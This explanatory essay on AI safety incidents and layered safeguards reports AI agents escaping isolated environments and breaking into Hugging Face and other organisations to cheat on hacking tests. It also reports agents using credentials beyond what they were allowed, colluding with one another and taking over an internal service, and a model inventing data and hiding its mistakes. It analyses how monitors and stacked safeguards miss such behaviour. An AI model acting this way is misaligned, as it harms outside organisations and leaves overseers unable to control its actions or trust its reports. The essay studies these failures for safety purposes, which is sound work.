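In July 2026 OpenAI gave examples of the failures that had made it pause internal use of its long-running model. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. After an hour of trying, it got out of its isolated environment and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

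Researchers had long worried about agents that leave an isolated environment or disregard an instruction, so the failures that OpenAI called novel were new mainly to its tests. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI had also designed its tests for models that work on shorter tasks, so the tests could miss failures that take longer to develop.

OpenAI noticed the problem because it had limited the trial and was monitoring it. It gave no dates for the first failure or its discovery, so the time between them is unknown. OpenAI wrote new tests, added a monitor that can pause a task, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. Then it restored limited access.

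To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating looks too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

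Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that this approach can work if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem. He thinks a company that only patches one failure after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The next case gives his warning some support. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it discovered that its agents had attacked another company during tests that its misbehaviour monitors did not cover.

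### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

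Most of this behaviour was of a known kind. OpenAI had for a decade studied models that cheat on their tasks. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an OpenAI employee told TIME anonymously that models had broken out of isolated environments before. The least expected part was probably that agents with separate tasks organised themselves into a group, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI believes this behaviour carried over from training in which it had allowed agents to cooperate.

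The harm occurred during a test of the models' capability, for which OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI had no comparable test of whether the models would keep to the task. It wrote one afterwards and found that the models' tendency to attack the systems around them could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Some tasks in the original test may also have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

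OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger, according to two accounts it published in August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in the hacking test | Staff on call traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
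| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
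| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials | The two companies realised they might be investigating the same attack |

OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face found out that it was under attack within five days. Both companies were too slow to interrupt the agents, which did much of the work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

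OpenAI was also lucky to find out when it did. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it would not have occurred if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

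Hugging Face might have found out that OpenAI's models were responsible without that call, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. It had also gone to the police before it knew whose models were involved, as Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

The warnings came early enough to act on. The internal team's sighting in late May came about six weeks before the break-in, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before it. OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. But a warning can look clearer afterward than it did at the time, particularly in a test of hacking skills, where activity that resembles an attack is normal. According to The Decoder, people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that its evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to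 keep up.

Even so, some of OpenAI's decisions look poor given what its staff knew at the time. On 27 June, the responders worked out that the agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. The leaders who handled the July response and decided whether to resume the tests either did not know about the messages or did not grasp what they meant. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later, still without the monitors for misbehaviour.

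OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common over the course of a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack. This trend would have been a useful warning before the test began. But OpenAI found it with monitors that it had improved after the attack, so it may not have been able to see the trend as clearly at the time.

After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also began to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. OpenAI says that by December its evaluations for GPT-6.2 covered agents that attack systems outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. In July, cooperation between agents had caught the company unprepared.

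### OpenAI's replay of the attack

OpenAI also examined whether its improved monitors would have caught the attack. In August it said that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a replay it reported in October, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it believes its staff would then have had time to interrupt the agents "well before" they could access external services.

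The main weakness of this claim is that OpenAI strengthened the monitors after it knew what the agents had done. In August the company wrote that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. They may also have become better at detecting unfamiliar behaviour, but detecting behaviour from this incident is poor evidence of that. Diario TI points out that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody had published an independent validation.

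A replay of a single attack also cannot measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every agent would have passed this test, but staff would soon have learned to ignore its alerts.

A replay also cannot show what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June a real alert reached staff who could have stopped the test, and they let it run. OpenAI has since changed its rules to make that less likely. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

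How much harm the alert could have prevented depends on which escape OpenAI counted from. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and another agent did so independently on the night of 9 July. Also on 9 July, an agent took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. An alert on 8 July would have come in time to protect that application, but one late on 9 July might not have. Either alert would have come more than 30 hours before the attack on Hugging Face.

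The replay shows that the records contained signs of the attack and that a monitor could recognise them. To measure how well the monitors would detect the next attack, OpenAI could stop adjusting them and let outsiders run them on a mixture of ordinary activity and incidents their designers had never seen. OpenAI already tests its monitors with simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red teams, which should give a better indication of how they handle unfamiliar behaviour than the replay does.

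### The escape of 20 September

The closest thing to a fair test of monitoring came on 20 September 2026, two months after the attack, when a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate. The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning.

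This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI had built the monitors before the event. By then, an escape to the internet was also near the top of its list of things to look for. The environment had a configuration error that OpenAI had missed, so monitoring made up for a failure of containment.

One success is compatible with a wide range of detection rates. By the same 95% standard as the 3/*n* rule, one success in one attempt rules out only detection rates below 5%. This assumes that people would have heard about the escape even if the monitors had missed it, which is doubtful because OpenAI itself might not have known.

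### Breaches that companies found weeks or months later

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later. Unauthorised access is among the most familiar failures in computer security, and it was on OpenAI's August list of misconduct to look for. By then, the company was already extending its monitors because of the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare incident happened more than three weeks before that attack but was discovered after it, so a list of known incidents drawn up at the end of July would have omitted it.

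At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, tests designed to measure a danger ended up causing harm. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, the earliest of which was in April. Anthropic was running the tests because it knew its models could hack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, that two of the models were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and that harmful code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

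Anthropic's routine monitoring was thin in the place where the breaches occurred. The company reviewed some of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and the breaches fell within that part, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). If each transcript has a 0.2% chance of selection, a breach that spans 100 transcripts has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample at all:

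1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.18

The reviewer then still has to recognise it.

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. The disclosure date implies that Anthropic found the earliest breach at most three to four months after it happened. Anthropic later suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training.

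### What disclosed cases can show

These seven cases show that release tests can miss a failure the company already worries about, as they did with GPT-4o. They also show that a company can receive a warning and fail to act on it, and that an agent can enter someone else's systems without its developer finding out for weeks. One well-documented case is enough to support each of these claims.

We cannot tell from these cases how often such failures happen, because people can disclose only the failures that somebody has found. Suppose that AI systems cause 20 break-ins and 200 quiet failures, such as invented figures in reports, and that companies find 90% of the break-ins but only 5% of the quiet failures. The public record would contain 18 break-ins and 10 quiet failures, even though quiet failures were ten times as common. Calculator hacking is a real example of a quiet failure.

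The average detection delay in such a sample is also too short, because failures that take a long time to find are still missing from it. Suppose that failures occur at a steady rate for a year, and that a third take a week to find, a third take six months and a third take two years. By the end of the year, people will have found about 98% of the first group, half of the second and none of the third. About two thirds of the known cases will then have a delay of one week, twice the true share.

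A company that finds a failure may not publish it. In September 2026 OpenAI described six more cases of misbehaviour, including one in which a model used a credential it had found online and then made up the earnings figures it had been looking for. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI also warned readers not to treat the six cases as a guide to how often misalignment occurs.

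The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI announced new reporting rules at the same time. It now aims to publish an incident within six business days of deciding that the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if the case needs a closer look, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other companies, can take longer. The rules should reduce the delay, but OpenAI's own technical staff still decide which cases to publish.

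One of the six disclosures included a rate, which made it more useful than a description of a single event. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes telling itself to hide mistakes or invent missing data in about 2% of the summaries it made of its own work during training. With similar figures for successive models, outsiders could tell whether a problem was becoming more common. A growing number of disclosures is not enough to establish this, because it may reflect more failures, better monitoring or greater openness.

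For the same reason, the seven cases cannot be used to rank companies. Five concern OpenAI and two concern Anthropic, but a company that monitored nothing and published nothing would have no cases. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them, and outside checks have been limited. The fullest outside check concerns Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important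 to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth in the investigation (METR, 2026).

OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their work therefore doesn't cover the sighting in late May or OpenAI's discovery of the attack on 19 and 20 July. It is good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's account of how it missed the signs rests mainly on its own investigation. Hugging Face provides a partial check, since it detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

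In all seven cases in the sample, people had described the general kind of failure beforehand, although OpenAI's tests did not cover long tasks or cooperation between agents with separate assignments. Companies mostly lacked a test for the failure, a monitor in the right place or a person who acted on the warning. This is evidence that these particular failures were foreseeable, but the sample, like the incident databases, is much weaker evidence about unlisted risks in general.

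### Detection delays compared

The known delays range from less than 15 minutes to as much as four months. Differences in monitoring are a more likely explanation for this range than the kind of failure, because the fastest and slowest discoveries both involved agents that reached systems outside their permitted environment. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were off during the July tests and on during the September training run. Anthropic was sampling 0.2% of the traffic in which its breaches occurred.

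The July and September delays can't be compared directly. By September, OpenAI's staff had spent two months preparing for another escape, and the company had changed its rules, monitors and environments. The September delay is also measured from an escape onto the internet, while the Hugging Face delays are measured from the break-in that followed the July escape. OpenAI's first alert came 11 days after that escape, which happened on 8 July.

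| Case | Had people described this kind of failure? | Who noticed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, but no release test measured it | Users and OpenAI staff | About 3 days |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Yes | Anthropic | Unknown, as Anthropic gave no start date |
| Long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Yes, but the tests suited shorter tasks | OpenAI, in a limited internal trial | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no dates |
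| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Yes | Anthropic | At most 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | Yes | OpenAI, in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Mostly, though the tests did not cover cooperation between agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI |
| Training run, 20 September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI's automated monitors | Less than 15 minutes |

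## Whether several safeguards together catch what each one misses

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI's containment failed, but its monitoring worked. Developers layer safeguards in the hope that, as in this case, one will catch what another misses. Engineers also call this approach defence in depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first International AI Safety Report, describes four layers: training that limits harmful behaviour, filters and other controls in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. According to the paper, developers combine safeguards because each has limits. How much the combination helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same things.

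### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied how accidents happen. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

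Reason thought that most accidents combine active failures with latent conditions. Active failures are the mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and people who write procedures leave in the system, and they can go unnoticed for years. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, letting the hacking test continue after an alert was an active failure. The earlier decision to run such tests without monitors for misbehaviour created a latent condition.

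The particular form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but Reason argued that people can find and correct latent conditions before an accident. This is encouraging for risks that are hard to anticipate. At OpenAI, for example, noticing that the monitors were off did not require predicting what the agents would do.

The Swiss cheese model can mislead because it suggests that the holes in safeguards line up by chance. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that it draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. The model therefore fits a tired nurse's mistake better than a criminal's attack, since a criminal searches for a way through and can use it again until someone closes it.

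Several safeguards can also fail at once from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient. Staff label the scans, the surgeon marks the site on the patient's body, and someone compares the mark with the medical record. All three can fail in an emergency, because a hurried technician may mislabel the scan, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon marks the site, and nobody may have time to check the record. Reason's account of the Chernobyl disaster includes another common-cause failure, in which the operators switched off one safety system after another.

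### The arithmetic of layers

Monitoring prevents harm only if every step from recording to response works, so the chances of success multiply. With layered safeguards a single success is enough, so the chances of failure multiply instead. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful events, the share that gets past all of them is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards seem to make one very good one.

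The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that one failing makes another neither more nor less likely to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this can matter. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they failed independently. If they always failed under the same conditions, all ten would fail together one time in ten, so nine of them would add no protection.

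Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can greatly increase the number of harmful events that get past all of them. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful events, and a tenth of each one's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause alone lets through 1% of harmful events. Each safeguard independently misses about 9.1% of the other 99%, so all three together miss a further 0.99 × 0.091<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.07%. In total, about 1.1% of harmful events get through, roughly eleven times the 0.1% that would get through if all the misses were independent.

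For *n* safeguards that each miss a share *p*, with a fraction *β* of the misses due to the shared cause, the share that gets through is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Only the part after the plus sign shrinks as the developer adds safeguards.

| Number of safeguards, each missing 10% | Gets through if misses are independent | Gets through if a tenth of misses share a cause |
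|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely lower the total miss rate. Halving the misses from the shared cause would cut it from 1.1% to about 0.6%. But the developer would first have to know that the shared cause exists, and they cannot learn that from the individual safeguards' miss rates.

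### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The classic test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), concerned ordinary software. It examined the idea that several teams should write separate programs for the same job and let the majority decide the answer. Engineers were already using versions of this idea in critical systems. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Some supporters thought voting would allow each program to be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

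Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

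Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times, according to a calculation from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

In the most extreme pair, one of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all the same cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would most likely never have failed together. A system that went wrong only when both programs did would have been no safer than the Virginia program alone.

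Several of the student programmers made the same kind of mistake, and Knight and Leveson did not find that they had copied from one another or that the specification was unclear. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. More than one programmer remembered that this angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

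There are two possible explanations for overlapping failures, and both could apply to AI. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, which tend to be subtle. In that case, the failures that remain after a careful release process would overlap more than the ones testers removed.

The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, most of them by people with less than a year of work experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements. They concluded only that separately written programs may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, and did not claim that the method never works. The tenfold excess is good evidence that separate development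 does not guarantee independent failures, though the figure itself cannot be applied to AI safeguards.

The assumption that failures are independent came from hardware, where it is better justified. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that parts which wear out physically tend to fail independently, so a spare helps a great deal. Software fails because of design mistakes instead, and a copy has the same mistakes.

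Testing cannot show that safeguards fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. If two safeguards each miss one harmful event in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same event about once in 100 million. Under the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 300 million harmful events without a joint miss to confirm that rate directly. A company that quotes such a figure has almost certainly multiplied two measured rates and assumed independence.

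### What AI safeguards have in common

A developer's safeguards are usually less independent than the students' programs were. OpenAI built its monitors on its own models, and it also uses language models to grade test results and to simulate the tools an agent will use. If these models share a weakness, the test, the monitor and the agent could all fail on the same case.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was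 higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design, and between more accurate models even if their makers and designs differed.

Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. But in the same study, Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to monitoring, in which one model marked the answers of others. The marking model overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A monitor that shares its origins with the agent it checks could miss the agent's errors for the same reason.

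*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar overlap in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect match. One plausible cause is that the models were trained on much the same public text. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would appear among any good forecasters.

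An attacker could also tamper with shared training data. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it produce undesired outputs in response to particular prompts. If a company builds an agent and its monitor from the same base model, both may inherit the weakness.

Several safeguards also depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's reviewing model and its investigating agent both read it, and so do the graders that measure several kinds of deception before release. When the reasoning becomes less informative, as OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra, all of these safeguards weaken together, though network logs and limits on an agent's permissions do not.

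Finally, one company usually controls all the layers, so a single decision can remove several of them. OpenAI, for example, switched off many of its usual safeguards for the hacking tests of July 2026. Releasing a model's weights has a similar effect, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters and monitors and train away its refusals. According to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make a model forget harmful knowledge. Filtering such knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer.

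### Shared weaknesses of alignment methods

Diagrams of layered safeguards usually show training a model to behave well as one layer, but developers can combine several training methods within it. Dung and Mai examined whether seven such methods would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a method, such as a sudden jump in ability, a model that learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved, or collusion between AI systems.

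Three safety methods that fit easily into current practice share almost all their weaknesses. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In the second, an AI system rates the answers according to written rules. In the third, weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge all three to be vulnerable to capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment and training that carries over dangerously to new situations. All three also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

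Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two other methods. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge and may expose each other's falsehoods, which could reveal early deception. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns of internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty. This could prevent emergent misalignment, which debate does not protect against. Nobody yet knows whether debate works well in practice or whether the two methods can be combined in a leading model. Dung and Mai also think both methods would remain vulnerable to dangerous generalization.

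This analysis rests on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. In their table, they list iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. More fundamentally, two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, so the comparison can identify possible common causes of failure but cannot provide a value for *β*.

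Their advice about research still follows from the arithmetic. They recommend prioritizing methods that fail differently from existing ones, even over methods that fail less often. A safeguard that misses 30% of events, independently of the others, stops 70% of what they miss. One that misses only 5% may stop nothing new if the others also miss those events.

### Rules and language models as gates for agents

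AI agents provide a direct test of this advice because many companies use gates, which are programs that check each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five gates on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate used 174 rules to look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges.

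| Pair of gates | Misses of each alone | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding a second language model cut the misses by half, but it would have cut them by nine tenths if the two models' errors had been independent. The rules were slightly worse on their own, but they caught many more of the first model's misses than the second model did.

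Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share of harmful actions that all the gates miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For the two language models, ln *P* / ln *g* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The rules and the language model together count as about 2 layers. Across all the pairs, two language models counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a language model as 1.8 to 2.1.

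A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. Yang added rules about cloud computing, which reduced the rule gate's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the rule gate was combined with any three of the language models, the combination caught exactly the same harmful actions as before, because the models already caught the extra ones. A company that compared gates one at a time would have seen the new rules as an improvement, even though they added no protection in these combinations.

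The evidence that the rules fail almost independently of the language models has limits. The rules had been tuned or patched on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, they missed 52.9% of harmful actions, and their failures overlapped more with those of the language models. No attacker was trying to get past the gates, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The study is also a single-author preprint. Some actions are hard for any judge, so how much of the overlap between language models comes from a shared flaw cannot be determined from the data. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%.

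Some gates can also refer an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. One language model did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang's conclusions about five questions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss. Whether a referral catches a harmful action depends on what the person does. OpenAI's staff, for example, received an alert about the hacking test and let it run.

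### Evidence by type of harm

Measurements of single safeguards are easier to find than measurements of several together. The table gives one result for each type of harm.

| Type of harm | What someone measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known prohibited content | Safety training of small models (Angell and colleagues) | In 10,000 answers per request, at least one harmful answer to 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B |
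| Cyber misuse | Monitors that screen requests (Google DeepMind) | Known tricks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method |
| Deception about tool use | Forecast before release (Williams and colleagues) | 198 cases per 100,000 answers forecast, 207 actual |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Monitoring of a training run (OpenAI) | One escape flagged within 15 minutes, with no published detection rate |
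| Slow harm to users | Forecast of answers that encourage emotional reliance (Williams and colleagues) | 11 cases per 100,000 answers forecast, 32 actual |
| Unlisted risks | Audit of conversations after release (Williams and colleagues) | No new kind found, though kinds rarer than about 3 in 100,000 could have escaped notice |

Researchers have also begun to measure how the failures of different safeguards overlap for known prohibited content. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares pairs of defences against attempts to get forbidden answers from a chatbot, and describes a problem that has no solution yet. Shared failures can be measured only when safeguards fail, so a test of ordinary size reveals less about them as the safeguards improve. In one set of tests, a model that screened for harmful content blocked 96% of the attempts, and its correlation with every other safeguard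 was near zero. The model failed too rarely for this result to show whether it was independent of the others.

### Biological and cyber misuse

One way around part of this problem is to measure a safeguard only on the cases that got past another. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, with weapons as the main concern. On 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around the safeguards, the model's own training failed 86% of the time. With the filters added, 4.4% of attempts succeeded. The filters therefore missed about 5% of what the training had let through:

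4.4 / 86 ≈ 0.05

This figure already includes any overlap between the two layers, so it doesn't depend on assuming they are independent. It applies only to attempts like those the company chose for the test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a general way around the safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that they found one for every system they tested. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes with one model to more than seven hours with another released six months later. This large improvement should deter people with little skill or patience, but it doesn't measure the safeguards' miss rate, and it offers less protection against someone who can buy or copy a method that an expert has found.

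Estimates based on single attempts are less reliable when attackers can try repeatedly. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers using prompt injection, which is input written to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of them would produce this result, since 0.93<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5. Bengio and colleagues add that an attacker can defeat several layers by designing an attack for each. The time and skill this takes are then more useful to measure than the chance that every layer happens to miss the same attack.

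Some safeguards against weapons do not involve AI. A supplier that checks who buys dangerous materials does not share a base model or training data with any chatbot, so its failures should have little in common with the chatbot's. The measurements described here do not include such checks. The 2025 update also leaves out society's resilience, although its diagram shows resilience as the last slice.

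### Deception and unauthorised actions

Evidence about deception often comes from the same safeguard that is meant to catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a monitor reading the model's reasoning flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's answers in real use as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. This suggests that training became better at preventing deception. But the rate would also have fallen if the newer model had become better at leaving deception out of its reasoning, which would make the monitor less effective. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs evidence from outside the reasoning. For deception about tool use, a tester can check a log of tool calls to see whether the model opened the file it claims to have read.

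Of the studies here, Yang's comes closest to measuring how well whole stacks of safeguards catch unauthorised actions. Yang found only one earlier study that measured how the failures of stacked defences overlap, and it covered single exchanges with a chatbot, not agents. The actions in Yang's collections were written for testing. Each gate also checked only one action at a time, so a stack that did well could still miss a harmful plan made up of acceptable actions.

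Yang's evidence suggests that the network logs in OpenAI's later layers should be more useful than another language model reading the same transcript, but OpenAI has not published the rates that would confirm this. The useful figures would be the share of real or simulated incidents that each layer missed on its own and the share that all the layers missed.

### Slow harm and unlisted risks

Safety training, filters and most monitors assess a single answer or conversation, so they can all miss harm that builds up slowly. A user's dependence on a chatbot, for example, may grow over hundreds of conversations that each seem harmless enough to pass. Adding another monitor that reads conversations one at a time would not solve this problem. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues count answers that encourage emotional reliance, which are a warning sign, but they do not count users who came to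 harm. They therefore cannot show how often safeguards miss the harm itself. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow users over months and compare those who had the safeguard with those who did not.

With unlisted risks, the shared cause is the list. A developer uses it to choose what to test, what the model should refuse, what a filter should block and what a monitor should flag. A harm missing from the list can pass through all four. This fits the invented example in which three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful events and a shared cause accounts for a tenth of their misses. Suppose the shared cause is that 1% of harmful events are of an unlisted kind. A tester who works from the list will use only the other kinds, and on those the three safeguards together miss

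0.091<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.00075

or 0.075%. In real use they miss about 1.1%, some 14 times as much. Every test was accurate, and even a test of all three safeguards together showed no sign of the shared cause.

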